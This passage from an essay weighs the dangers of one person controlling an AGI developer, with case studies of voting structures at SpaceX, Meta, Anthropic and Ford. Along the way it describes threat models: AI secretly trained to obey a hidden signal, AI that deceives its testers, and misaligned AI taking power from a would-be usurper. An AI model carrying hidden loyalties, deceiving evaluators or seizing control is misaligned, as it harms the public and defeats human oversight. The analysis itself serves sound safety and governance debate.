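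AI could also have hidden loyalties. Suppose an army buys military robots controlled by a company's AI, and somebody at the company has secretly trained the AI to obey him when he gives a signal. The robots could pass every test and follow their officers' orders for years, and the army wouldn't know that he could take control of them. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and fewer people would have a chance to notice it.

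The remaining route is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A few people could keep the best system for themselves and sell everyone else a much weaker one. They could use the better one to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computer networks or persuade people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes less violent versions, in which a company or country with a temporary lead files huge numbers of patents or shapes regulation so that its rivals can never catch up.

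A chief executive with no shares could try any of these things, but single-person ownership makes them easier because the owner has fewer people to deceive. A hired executive who reserved the best system for himself would have to hide this from directors who could dismiss him. An owner with most of the votes can choose directors who won't ask, or tell the board that he is restricting access for security reasons. This reason might be true, since the company would have to protect such a system from thieves and foreign spies.

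Better alignment doesn't remove the danger that someone will use AI to seize power, and may increase it, because an AI system that reliably does what its developers intend will do so even when they intend something terrible. Poor alignment is no protection either. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to give it weapons or access to important computer networks, and he could not easily have other people check on it without revealing the plot. If the system had goals of its own, it could then take power from him, causing the kind of catastrophe that alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

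This argument assumes that AI becomes capable enough to replace most of the people a coup requires, and that nobody else has an equally good system. A government with its own AI could probably stop an owner who was only a few months ahead. The argument is much weaker if several companies remain close together than if one gets far ahead.

### Nobody can remove the owner

A board can dismiss a reckless or cruel chief executive, but it can't remove an owner with most of the votes, however badly he behaves. In an ordinary business this is tolerable, because customers and employees can go elsewhere and the business will eventually fail if it is run badly enough. The owner of AGI might not face those limits, since everyone might need what he sells.

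The outcome would be worse if a single owner also used AGI to take control of a government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, in the same category as extinction, because humanity would have no chance to learn from the mistake and could never recover its full potential. Dictatorships have usually ended when the ruler died, lost a war or lost the support of his own side. AI soldiers and police would not desert the owner, and an AI advantage over other countries would make a foreign defeat less likely.

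This is a problem even if the owner means well, because he may be wrong about what is good for people, or his judgement may decline with age. Successful founders have often been right about many difficult things, which may make them especially slow to accept that they are wrong about this one. The directors of a corporation with dispersed ownership could replace such a leader, though they might not, but nobody can replace a single owner.

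### Succession

Even an ideal owner would eventually die, and his shares would pass to his relatives or whoever he had named in his will. These heirs may have no interest in AI or experience of running a company. Altman's testimony about Musk's children illustrates the problem, but it applies to any founder with most of the votes. A board appointing a chief executive can at least interview several candidates.

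The risk of misuse grows with every change of owner. If each new owner has a 10% chance of being someone who would misuse AGI, the chance that at least one of the first three would is 27%. A corporation usually changes its chief executive more often than a family fortune changes hands, so it is more likely to have a bad leader at some point. But a corporation can dismiss its chief executive, whereas heirs with voting control can stay for life. The comparison therefore depends on how well boards remove bad leaders, and on whether a bad leader could do something irreversible before the board acted.

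Inheritance sometimes divides control. Several children might inherit equal shares and disagree, or sell some to pay tax. Heirs can also keep joint control, as the Walton family has at Walmart. An owner who dislikes either prospect could leave his votes to a trust with independent trustees, though he would have to choose them well, and they might later choose poor successors.

With AGI, an owner might instruct a loyal AI system to keep running the company as he wished after his death. Nobody would inherit the power to change his instructions, so his mistakes could go uncorrected. Grey and Segerie call the general problem value lock-in, in which present moral and political views become fixed before people have had time to improve on them. A board could also try to fix its views permanently, but several people would have to agree on them first.

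### People who seek control

The person who controls a company alone is usually someone who wanted control and bargained for it, not someone picked at random. Suppose that 10 out of 100 founders would abuse control over AGI, and that 8 of those 10 insist on having it, but only 18 of the other 90 do. Then 26 founders insist on control, and 8 of them, about 31%, would abuse it, roughly three times the 10% rate among all founders.

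These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much more often dangerous people insist on control than others do. A founder may want control because he is afraid of what investors, or a rival like Google, would do with AGI. Musk said he feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, and he may have meant it. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether someone wants power to stop others from abusing it or wants it for himself, and he may not know either.

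Corporations have a selection problem too, because chief executives also compete for their jobs. Before Altman had the job, Sutskever and Brockman told him that they couldn't fully trust his judgements because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. They were asking him to explain himself, and a board could keep asking after he was appointed, whereas a founder who has secured a majority of the votes no longer has to answer.

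### How far the defences of a single owner hold

One defence of single-person ownership is that it makes clear who is to blame. If a corporation's product kills people, the chief executive can say the board approved it, the directors can say they relied on the engineers, and the engineers can say they had warned their managers. A sole owner who approved the release has none of these excuses, and knowing this may make him more careful.

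The defence works for harms that courts already deal with, such as fraud or a defective product. It works less well for a catastrophe that costs more than the owner has, and hardly at all if he has become more powerful than the courts, because they could no longer punish him. Critics of single-person ownership worry about this last case most.

A sole owner is also freer than a hired executive to turn down profit, but that freedom would not restrain him if he wanted AGI for something other than profit. He might also want profit to pay for another project. OpenAI's story about the city on Mars, if accurate, describes an owner who was indifferent to money for its own sake but still wanted $80 billion.

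A third defence is that an owner can bind himself in writing. Musk's 2017 plan was a rough attempt at this, since it set out how his share of the board would fall. But a promise in the company's own rules has little force if the owner holds all the votes, because he can change the rules. To bind himself, he would have to give someone else enforceable rights, for example by letting independent trustees veto rule changes or appoint most of the directors. This defence therefore works by reducing the owner's sole control.

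The owner would also have more reason to break the promise as the company got closer to building AGI. He might be sued, but keeping control of AGI could be worth far more to him than the lawsuit would cost. This was essentially why Sutskever and Brockman didn't want to rely on Musk's intentions. The best time to bind an owner is early, when he has less to give up and courts and employees can still make him comply. Even then, trustees couldn't enforce a rule against secret access to AGI unless they could find out who was using it.

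Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose practical safeguards like these. Developers would build AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several groups instead of a few insiders. A single owner could adopt all of these safeguards, and would then be much safer than a corporation that adopted none. But if he can cancel them on his own, people have to rely on his continued good will unless the government requires the safeguards.

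### Corporations can seize power too

The remaining reply is that a corporation might also use AI to take power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or even person. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive, who need not own the company, and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to its next AI system. Without proper oversight, some of them could gradually start using the system to gain power for themselves.

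In 2017, Musk feared that DeepMind's leader could become a dictator, even though Google owned the company. An executive with exclusive access to AGI may be able to ignore the shareholders, however many there are. Dispersed ownership protects people only if directors or employees learn of a plan to seize power while they can still stop it.

This reply seriously weakens the claim that corporate ownership is safe, but it does less to defend single-person ownership. The executive has to avoid being caught, because somebody has the legal right to dismiss him before he succeeds. A sole owner already has the right to decide who uses the system, so the early steps may break no rule. A dispersed corporation could also seize power openly, with its board's approval and for its shareholders' benefit. That would require several directors to agree to something most of them would probably consider a crime,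 and any one of them could report it. This protection would be weakest in a company whose chief executive had chosen all the directors, because he could expect them to agree with him.

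## The case that it does not matter who builds it

The fear that an owner will use AGI to seize power assumes that AGI would obey its owner. If it wouldn't, an owner's intentions would matter little, which is why some people think ownership makes little difference. Others think competition leaves every owner with the same choices, or that any developer who won the race outright would be dangerous.

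These three arguments describe different situations, so they can't be combined into one. An owner can't become a dictator if the AI ignores him, and once he has beaten his rivals, they can no longer hurry him. Someone who accepts all three arguments must think they apply to different possible futures, or to different stages of the same one.

### An AI that serves no owner

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the most extreme version of the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies alignment, and Nate Soares is its president. They argue that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They expect such a system to develop goals that conflict with ours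 and to win easily.

*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the book's website, argues that it makes no difference whether good or bad people build an AI, because it doesn't automatically take on the preferences of the people around it. Engineers don't know how to give an AI the goals they want, so a kind owner would fail in much the same way as a cruel one.

They also don't think being careful would help much. Scientists understood the Chernobyl reactor, and its operators neglected their safety manuals, so more conscientious operators might have prevented the accident. AI engineers have no comparable manual, so although an owner can order them to be careful, nobody can tell them exactly what to do.

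When OpenAI was founded, the blogger Scott Alexander complained in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that Musk and Altman talked about who would "use" superhuman AI as if it were a microwave. An interviewer had asked them what would happen if Dr. Evil used it. Alexander said he would cry tears of joy, because somebody would at least have managed to control it. Google can fix Google Maps when it gives dangerous directions, but an AI cleverer than its developers might not let them fix it.

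Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to current techniques and understanding, so an owner who waited for better ones might succeed. Their argument also depends on how likely alignment is to succeed, and they give today's engineers almost no chance. If the chance is close to zero for everyone, even a very good owner can't raise it much, but if it is 10%, an owner might raise or lower it by several points.

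Other people who worry about AI are more optimistic. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) expects developers to mostly succeed in giving AI systems goals that people would recognize as broadly good. He finds current models kinder and more honest than people. But he admits that future models may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward results, which could give them worse goals. The good behaviour of today's models is also weak evidence about systems that could deceive the people testing them.

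### What competition leaves to the owner

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its closest rival. Its owner can spend up to six months testing a new system and still release it first. A careful owner might use all six months, and a careless one only two weeks. If the lead shrinks to two weeks, the careful owner also has to stop testing after two weeks or let the rival release first. The owner's character therefore matters less as the lead gets shorter.

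If a careful owner chooses to fall behind, a less careful rival releases its system first, and the careful owner may also lose investors and engineers. After a few years, most of the leading companies might belong to people who were willing to hurry, even if many of the original owners were not.

OpenAI worried about its rivals even though it had no ordinary owners. On 1 October 2022, Altman told its board in an email that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware, before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit.

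At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and Altman has said that he held no shares in it, so shareholder votes and a personal stake are poor explanations for his proposal. But he may also have thought that having fewer powerful models in circulation would be safer, and we can't tell from the email whether another chief executive would have wanted the same thing.

Rivalry has probably sped up the whole industry. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) says the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the contest between the two companies. Both had adopted unusual structures to protect a mission from the pursuit of profit, but they still raced each other.

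Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Altman had said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. A month later, he told employees that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He may believe both, but they will be hard to reconcile if a rival is about to overtake OpenAI. Still, OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026, so competition can't have removed all room for caution.

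Developers could gain more freedom to act by agreeing to slow down together. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Altman complained to staff that hardly any of the proposals for a "speed limit" were workable. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* also stresses how hard it would be to get every leading developer to agree.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a body to regulate themselves, while Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest labs from smaller competitors. Competition could still be driving the companies' conduct despite this disagreement, because each company's position also suits its business. So the disagreement is weak evidence that their owners' principles make a difference.

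People who believe that ownership is decisive can make the race worse. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports that a podcaster asked Altman why Musk, Sutskever, Mira Murati and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all left OpenAI. Altman replied that people come to trust only themselves to build the technology because so much is at stake. He named nobody and is not neutral about his competitors, but his description also fits OpenAI, which Musk wanted as a counterweight to Google. Each founder who starts a company because he distrusts the others adds a competitor, which leaves all of them less time to be careful.

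### One winner, whoever it is

In October 2026, Altman described to OpenAI's employees three ways the race to build superintelligence might end. The Information broke the story in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, reporting that he "told employees". Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) places his remarks in an internal meeting, though some later accounts, including one by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, call them a memo. The remarks reached the press through unnamed sources.

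One possibility was an international agency like the one that monitors nuclear energy. It would audit the most powerful AI systems before release and track the world's computing power. Altman reportedly favoured this. Another was the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in which the leading labs would merge into one organization modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply AI to the participating countries.

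Altman called the remaining possibility the "Eliezer plan". One developer would build an AI that could improve itself, and would become rich and powerful enough to shut out its rivals, or "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI companies need. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman said, according to The News. The name refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had used burning all GPUs as an example of what responsible developers might need an AI to do to stop reckless ones, according to Antena 3. The name doesn't suit the plan, which depends on controlling a superintelligence, because Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to do that.

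Altman's objection applies to any company that wins, including his own. According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he also said in the podcast interview that he feared "one person or company or country" would become far too powerful, and that several competing projects would be much better for the world. On this view, nobody should win outright, so it hardly matters whether a founder or a board controls the winner. Altman has an interest in saying this, since a rival might overtake OpenAI.

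But the Demis plan would also produce a single winner, and Altman apparently doesn't consider it terrible. The main difference is that many companies and countries would presumably share control under the Demis plan, so his objection to the Eliezer plan is partly about ownership. If sharing control makes a single winner less dangerous, a corporation whose board can overrule its chief executive should be at least a little safer than a company that one person controls. Such a corporation would still be much less safe than an international body, because most people own no shares in it and would have no say.

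Keeping several developers at a similar stage makes an outright winner less likely, but it also shortens the lead that a careful owner could use for testing. Someone who worries about both a single winner and rushed testing can't rely on competition alone, and needs an international agency or some other way to slow everyone down.

In 2015, Alexander was less afraid of a single winner. He asked whether Google's co-founder Larry Page would be a worse ruler than the ones we have if Google took over the world. He would have preferred constitutional government, but didn't think bad government was comparable to human extinction. He also noted that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and mostly failed to press its advantage. But AI that improves itself might give its owner a much bigger advantage than a few years' monopoly on the bomb. And if American restraint had something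 to do with who was in charge, the example supports the view that the winner's identity matters.

### Careful and careless developers

Alexander thought people worried too much about who would use AI, but he thought it mattered a great deal who built it. He imagined a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and is willing to test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. If Dr. Good wins, his AI protects human values, but if Dr. Amoral wins, his AI has no concern for people and probably kills them.

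If Dr. Amoral skipped the tests, the result would be the same whether he was cruel or sincerely wanted to cure every disease. Alexander can therefore reply to the objection that nobody can control a superintelligence by saying that a careful developer might make it controllable. He and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagree about whether more testing would reveal what is wrong with a system and whether engineers could then fix it. If neither were possible, Dr. Good's extra years would be wasted unless he used them to find a completely different method.

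Alexander argued against OpenAI's original plan to publish its research. In his example, Dr. Amoral could download Dr. Good's work and run it while Dr. Good was still testing, so the most careless person in the world would set the pace. He worried most about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from fairly weak to superhuman within weeks or months. If progress is slow, developers can correct mistakes as they go. He accepted that the main question would then be who controls the resulting systems. Much later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he wrote that publishing a model is the only way to make it truly the user's property, though criminals can use it too.

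"The Free World Must Prevail" in *Situational Awareness* applies similar reasoning to countries. It argues that democracies need a healthy lead over authoritarian rivals because both sides would abandon caution in a close race. The lead is supposed to improve safety by giving the better side some margin for error, but this works only if the leader uses the extra months for testing. An owner who uses them to get further ahead gains power without making the system any safer.

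### What the owner's values decide

Once an AI reliably obeys its owner, a lot depends on what the owner wants. Davidson compares a takeover by a person with an obedient AI to a takeover by an AI acting on its own, and leans towards thinking the person's would be worse. He calls his piece a rough research note and isn't very confident in it.

Some of his reasons are about people in general. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and the worse ones are more likely to seek power, as with founders who insist on control. A human ruler may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he considers less likely in an AI. Humans are also more likely than an AI to make terrible mistakes, though a ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid many of them. However, someone who already ruled the world and had more than enough would have less reason to mistreat people.

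If people vary as much as Davidson thinks, the choice of owner could make a huge difference. But he also thinks the people who would actually seize power are mostly bad, so the difference between two owners who would both take over might be fairly small, and the better owner would mainly be the one who didn't try to seize power.

Good people might also abuse their power. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* moves away from its author's earlier view that the best protection was for good people to get to AGI first, and predicts that things will be so chaotic that even they will be tempted to abuse their power. This reduces the expected difference between owners but doesn't remove it.

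In Davidson's view, successful alignment could make things worse. Suppose extinction scores 0 and the best future people could hope for scores 100. If a misaligned AI would produce a future worth 40, and a vengeful owner with an obedient AI would produce one worth 25, making the AI obey him would lower the score by 15 points. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that he and several others had concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average than an AI takeover.

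### What a better owner is worth

A simple formula can combine these arguments. An owner's values affect the future directly if the AI obeys him and he gets a decisive lead, meaning one that nobody else can overcome. The direct gain from replacing a worse owner with a better one is:

direct gain = *p* × *L* × *D*

The expected gain from having the better owner is *p* × *L* × *D*, where *p* is the chance that the AI obeys its owner, *L* is the chance that one owner gets a decisive lead, and *D* is the difference between the futures the two owners would then produce. Suppose *L* is 0.3 and *D* is 20 points on the 100-point scale. If *p* is 0.1, the gain is 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.6 points. If *p* is 0.8, it is 4.8 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who expect alignment to fail care less about who the owner is.

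This formula leaves out Alexander's point that the owner may change *p*. Call the increase in *p* under the better owner Δ*p*, and suppose an aligned system is worth *V* points more than a misaligned one. The full gain is then:

total gain = (*p* × *L* × *D*) + (Δ*p* × *V*)

Here *p* is the chance of alignment under the worse owner and *V* is the value of alignment under the better one, so that nothing is counted twice. If the better owner raises the chance of alignment by 0.05 and *V* is 70, the second term adds 3.5 points. When *p* is 0.1, this is almost six times the direct gain. The direct gain is larger only when *p* is above about 0.58.

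The table shows how much a better owner is worth under different beliefs, with *V* fixed at 70 for simplicity.

| Belief | *p* | *L* | *D* | Δ*p* | Gain from the owner's values | Gain from better alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is nearly impossible for anyone | 0.01 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Alignment is hard, but care helps | 0.1 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 3.50 | 4.10 |
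| Alignment is likely, and care still helps | 0.8 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.05 | 4.80 | 3.50 | 8.30 |
| Alignment is likely, but close rivals force everyone to hurry | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Alignment is likely, but any winner would be about equally bad | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 3.50 | 3.98 |

The last row shows that the fear of a single winner does little by itself to make ownership irrelevant. Even if every winner would rule about equally badly, a better owner is worth almost four points because the AI is more likely to be aligned. Competition does more to make ownership irrelevant because it reduces both terms, leaving owners less time to be careful and making a decisive lead less likely.

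People who are unsure which row is right should average over the possibilities. Someone who is 90% sure that alignment is nearly impossible, and gives the remaining 10% to the most favourable row, should value a better owner at about 0.95 points, seven times as much as someone who is certain that alignment is nearly impossible.

The owner with better values may not be better at alignment. A well-meaning founder might keep her work secret because she doesn't trust her rivals, and so lose outside scientists who could have found flaws in it. If this lowered the chance of alignment by 0.05 instead of raising it, the second term would be −3.5. With *p* at 0.1, a kinder owner would then make the future 2.9 points worse.

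The case that ownership hardly matters depends on two claims. The first is that no owner can do much to improve the chance of alignment. The second is that the AI won't obey anyone, that nobody will get a decisive lead, or that all the likely winners would behave about equally badly. The second claim isn't enough on its own, because the owner could still affect alignment.

People who think alignment is difficult but possible should mostly ask which kind of owner would spend more on safety, accept outside criticism and delay a release. Corporate ownership looks worse by that standard if investors won't pay for caution, though a single owner who ignores his engineers could be just as bad. Single-person ownership is most dangerous if alignment works and one developer gets far ahead, so people who expect that should worry more about what the owner would do with his power and whether anyone could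 stop him.

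## Whether anyone in a corporation can overrule the person in charge

At some of the companies building frontier AI, directors and shareholders can't stop a chief executive who goes badly wrong, because one person or a few founders hold most of the votes. At others they have the legal right to do so, but people who have used such rights have sometimes failed. Corporate ownership therefore doesn't always provide the check that critics of single-person ownership expect from it.

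### Voting power at six AI companies

The table compares six developers in late 2026. Its last column covers derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors.

| Company | Who holds most of the votes | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can bring a derivative suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Elon Musk, about 82% | Musk | Musk | Holders of at least 3% of the shares |
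| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Generally any shareholder |
| Alphabet (owns Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half between them | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board | Generally any shareholder |
| Anthropic | Seven founders acting together, 50.1% on general matters | A trust elects four directors, the founders three | The board | Generally any shareholder, but only larger ones over its public purpose |
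| OpenAI | No single shareholder | Its nonprofit parent | The board | Generally any shareholder, but only larger ones over its public purpose |
| Microsoft | No single shareholder | All shareholders | The board | Generally any shareholder |

Microsoft is the only dispersed corporation of the six. Its largest shareholders are fund managers with less than a tenth of the votes each, so its directors don't owe their seats to any one person. In 2013 the directors pressed Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, to change the company faster, and an investment firm with under 1% of the shares also campaigned for faster change. Ballmer announced his retirement that August, without anyone having to go to court. This is roughly how a check on a chief executive should work, though he might have left soon anyway.

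At Meta, a majority of the other shareholders can vote for a proposal and still lose by a wide margin. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 2.2 billion ordinary shares and 342 million supervoting shares with ten votes each. The supervoting shares are about 13% of the total but carry 61% of the votes. Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of the votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal to abolish the arrangement.

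A proposal about data protection and AI chatbots won 21.3% of the vote at Meta's 2026 meeting, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, the other shareholders cast at most 39% of the vote, which means the proposal failed even though more than half of their votes supported it.

Shareholders also spent years raising children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* mentions that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Pressure from outside the company led to that agreement after the shareholders' votes had failed.

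Neither of Alphabet's founders has a majority of the votes alone, so if they disagree, the other shareholders can decide the matter. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no large block of votes, so unlike Zuckerberg, he could be forced out.

### SpaceX

Musk controls SpaceX through its Class B shares, which have ten votes each, compared with one for ordinary Class A shares. According to SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. Musk owns more than 90% of Class B, so he chooses those five, and his majority of all the votes lets him choose the other three.

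Under another rule, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. Even if all the other directors and every outside shareholder wanted him gone, they would need his consent.

Musk could keep this protection after selling most of his stake. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, so he needs only slightly more than that to have a majority of the class. That would be less than 4% of SpaceX's shares. The other shareholders could then outvote him on ordinary questions, but he would still elect most of the board and nobody else could dismiss him. Class B shares normally turn into Class A when their owner sells them, but they keep their ten votes each if he passes them to family members or certain trusts, so his heirs could inherit his position.

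Reports of Musk's voting power range from 82% to 85%, and both figures come from the prospectus. The 82% figure better reflects the votes he could cast after the share sale. The prospectus cover lists his voting power after the sale as 82.4%, or 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares offered to them. The ownership table lists 85.1% before the sale and 84.4% after it, but it includes 350 million Class B shares that Musk has an option to buy and can't vote until he does. Adding those shares to the cover figure raises it to about 83.4%. The remaining percentage point seems to come from a difference in counting, since the table's percentages imply that other people hold about 380 million Class B shares instead of 477 million.

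About a fifth of all the votes at SpaceX come from shares that Musk hasn't yet earned. The company granted him 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares in 2026, and he can vote them before he earns them. He keeps a billion of them only if the company reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. He would have a majority of the votes without any of these shares, but it is unusual to let someone vote shares tied to goals he may never reach.

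Shareholders who can't outvote a controller can sometimes sue him, but SpaceX has made that difficult. To bring a derivative suit, they need 3% of the outstanding shares, which would have cost about $53 billion at the offer price of $135. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach 3%, but that would take a lot of small investors. Apart from Musk, the only person in the prospectus's ownership table with that many shares is Antonio Gracias, a board member who holds them through his investment funds.

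A shareholder who meets the threshold must then overcome a presumption in Texas law that directors and officers acted in good faith and on an informed basis. They must prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act outside the company's legal powers. Even extreme carelessness isn't enough. A chief executive who released a dangerous AI system because he sincerely thought his engineers were worrying too much would probably not be held liable.

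SpaceX's bylaws also determine where a case goes. Under the prospectus, disputes go first to the Texas Business Court, and they go to arbitration in Houston only if another court makes a final decision not to transfer the case to that court. This differs from the rule that pension funds object to in a letter described by Fortune (2026), which would send all shareholder claims to binding arbitration. Shareholders give up jury trials either way, and can't bring a class action unless the company agrees. A court could still strike down some of these rules. As Ervine (2026) concludes in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*, they should prevent or discourage most suits.

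Even putting a proposal to a vote is hard. The proposer must have held either 3% of the voting shares or $1 million worth for six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds less than 18% of the votes combined, so even a shareholder whose proposal criticizes Musk must solicit his votes.

These rules cover disputes between SpaceX and its shareholders. People injured by a SpaceX product can still sue the company, and governments can still regulate or prosecute it. But these outsiders usually learn of a danger later than directors do, and most learn of it when it hurts somebody.

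### Anthropic

Anthropic has split control between two groups. It went public on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares, of which the public can buy only Class A. Two of the other classes consist of a single share each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Seven founders own the Class F share through Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and issuing more shares to investors can't reduce that. The founders decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them control the vote, as the news site Protos points out. Those four could outvote the other three founders and every outside investor together. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A holders' votes, so the public in effect decides.

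Founders can lose their place in Founder LLC for reasons that include quitting or selling too many shares. The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. According to the broadcaster KSL, Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so outsiders will need longer to replace them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which gives its trustees no claim on the profits. The trustees can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' 50.1% is enough to elect the other three. Two of those three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair.

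If Anthropic's board can dismiss its chief executive, as boards normally can, the trust's four directors could remove Amodei against the founders' wishes, but only if all four agreed. If each had a 70% chance of voting for dismissal and decided independently, all four would do so 24% of the time. On a board of seven such directors, none loyal to the founders, a majority would vote for dismissal 87% of the time.

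Real directors talk to one another, so the gap is probably smaller than that. The trustees can also replace a director who refuses to act, but this takes time, and they would have to know that something was wrong. The trustees serve part-time; the chair runs a global health charity, another runs a think tank, and a third is a Harvard physicist. If Amodei and his staff decided to hide a problem, the trustees might well not find out.

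The trust's strength also depends on who can change its powers. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule applied now, the founders would hold more than half of the votes needed.

Ben & Jerry's is a discouraging precedent for guardians of this kind. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories, and Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company that continued sales there. Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive and spun off its ice cream businesses (Fortune, 2026). The board had a say over the brand, but Unilever owned the business and could sell it without the board's consent.

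Anthropic's trustees are in a stronger position because they elect most of the board of the company itself, which has no parent. They still haven't had to use that power against the founders. Until they do, nobody can be sure that the directors they elect would side with the trust over the founders, who also run the company.

Delaware law also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic sue directors who fail to balance profit against the company's stated purpose. In a listed company, a group needs only $2 million worth of shares to sue, compared with $53 billion at SpaceX. But members of the public can't sue on this ground, however much the company's conduct endangers them, and courts give directors a lot of room in how they strike that balance.

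### Henry Ford and the Dodge brothers

In 1916 Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, enough to outvote all the other shareholders. John and Horace Dodge, who had supplied many of his parts, owned 10%. The company had been paying large special dividends, but Ford announced that it would stop paying them and spend the money on a huge new plant at River Rouge, near Detroit, while cutting the price of his cars. He said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of the business as widely as possible.

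The Dodge brothers sued. They needed money for the car company they had started, and Ford may have been trying to deprive a competitor of funds. The trial court ordered a dividend of $19.3 million and tried to stop the expansion. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend, ruling that a business exists mainly for its shareholders' profit and that directors can't run it for other ends. But it let Ford build his plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

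The minority shareholders overruled Ford, but only on the dividend he had refused to pay, and he received more than $11 million of it himself. The court left him free to decide how the company should grow and what risks it should take. Shareholders who wanted to stop an AI company's dangerous release would be asking for the kind of order that the Dodge brothers failed to get.

The victory also led Ford to remove the shareholders who could check him. He had resigned as president in favour of his son Edsel, and now said publicly that he would start a new company to make a better and cheaper car. The other shareholders owned 42% of the firm he was threatening to compete with. By July 1919 he had bought them all out for about $106 million, which left the Ford family as the only owners and no outside shareholder who could sue him.

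Sole family ownership worked well at first. River Rouge became one of the most impressive factories in the world, and in the early 1920s the Ford company made more than half of the cars sold in the United States. But Henry Ford insisted on keeping the Model T, introduced in 1908, long after Edsel and others thought he should replace it. William Knudsen, one of his best production managers, left after repeated clashes with him and went to General Motors, where he ran Chevrolet. Henry Ford gave up the Model T in 1927 and shut his factories for months to prepare its successor, while Chevrolet took the lead. By 1941 his company had less than a fifth of the market.

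Edsel Ford was president of the Ford Motor Company for more than twenty years, but his father, Henry, regularly overruled him. When Edsel died in 1943, Henry took the job back, though he was 79 and had suffered strokes. By 1945 the company was losing millions of dollars a month. Edsel's widow, Eleanor, threatened to sell her shares unless Henry handed control to her son, Henry Ford II. Henry's wife, Clara, sided with Eleanor, and he gave way. Henry Ford II hired professional managers, and the company recovered. It sold shares to the public in 1956.

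We can't tell how Ford would have done with outside shareholders in the 1920s. They might have backed a founder who had made them rich, and other carmakers with ordinary boards went bankrupt. But the family's intervention shows that a company without outside owners can still have somebody able to remove its leader. The relatives took about two years to act after Edsel's death, and much longer counting from when Henry's judgement began to fail. Customers could buy a Chevrolet during that time, but if a single company controlled AGI, the public might not have an alternative while they waited.

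### OpenAI's board in November 2023

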